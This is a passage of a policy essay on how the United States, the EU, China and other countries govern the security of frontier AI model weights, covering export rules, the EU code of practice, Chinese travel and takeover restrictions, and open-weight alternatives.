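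Lohn and Toner disagree less than this suggests. Removing legal obstacles helps a company that already wants better security, while a binding rule matters for one that would rather spend the money on research. The Financial Times' report in December strengthens Lohn's case because it suggests that years of voluntary effort had not brought even the leading companies fully to SL3. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must stop treating frontier AI security as a private business decision.

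Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. After the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. That position concerns releasing models, and a company could accept it and still oppose a rule that made its researchers work in sealed rooms.

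### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The requirement also applies to American developers that sell their models in Europe, though no US federal regulator has a comparable rule.

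A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The company then protects the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, for example by encrypting them and keeping a register of every device that holds a copy. A draft had named RAND's security level SL3 as the minimum, with higher levels for some models, but the final code dropped the reference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

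The introductory text of the EU's act mentions model theft by name, but the EU's main concern was the large-scale harm that anyone could do with a dangerous model. The code does not require protection against China or any other state. Like the withdrawn American rule, it exempts models weaker than the best open-weight model.

### China's control of its developers

Under rules in force since August 2023, Chinese developers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. This is a form of licensing, but its main purpose is to stop models from giving politically unacceptable answers. Before frontier models became a major concern, the state also bought stakes of about 1 per cent in units of ByteDance and Alibaba to supervise what the companies show their users. Such stakes can come with a seat on the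 board.

Travel limits are the Chinese measure most clearly connected with leaks. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain them to use in negotiations. The Information reported the next month that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These limits help protect research secrets but do very little to protect model weights from theft.

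China has also tried to prevent foreign takeovers of AI companies. In April 2026 its planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a company founded in China that had moved to Singapore. China was trying to keep skilled people and their know-how, and to discourage other founders from moving abroad. It was not protecting frontier weights, because the AI agent Manus became known for ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's.

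While Chinese companies publish their best models, nobody needs to steal the weights. Open release wins users abroad and helps developers recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection in a fast-changing field. But a company earns less from a model it gives away, and Beijing might not want every foreign government to have a Chinese model that is very good at finding software flaws. Alibaba has already kept its largest Qwen models closed while publishing smaller ones.

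If China's models catch up, the argument for no longer releasing their weights becomes stronger, and Beijing would then face the same security problem as Washington. It might face that problem sooner if Chinese companies were improving a stolen American model, because publishing the result could expose the theft.

### Countries without a frontier developer

The June order showed how quickly a country can lose access to American AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet British customers lost the model along with everyone else. If Anthropic had found a way to separate American users from foreign ones, only users in allied countries and other foreign users would have lost it. Mondaq's lawyers warn that companies abroad now face a real risk of losing tools they need to operate.

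Governments in these countries have little influence over American decisions, and they may not be told about a dangerous new model in time to prepare for attacks with it. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If a rival stole such a model, an ally's network defenders might have to defend against the stolen copy without access to the original.

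An American company that keeps model weights in a foreign data centre has another site to defend, where security may be weaker and the local intelligence service may want access. The January 2025 rule would have required a licence for this. Without it, the company decides, though the Commerce Department could still impose restrictions by letter. A country that wants to host American models could attract companies by offering security that meets their standards, but they would still have to trust the host.

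Open-weight models give such countries an alternative that Washington cannot cut off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one. A government that keeps its own copy of a Chinese model would still need imported hardware to run it, and the model would be several months behind the frontier. It may be good enough for most public services, but it may not be good enough to defend networks against a state with a stolen frontier model.
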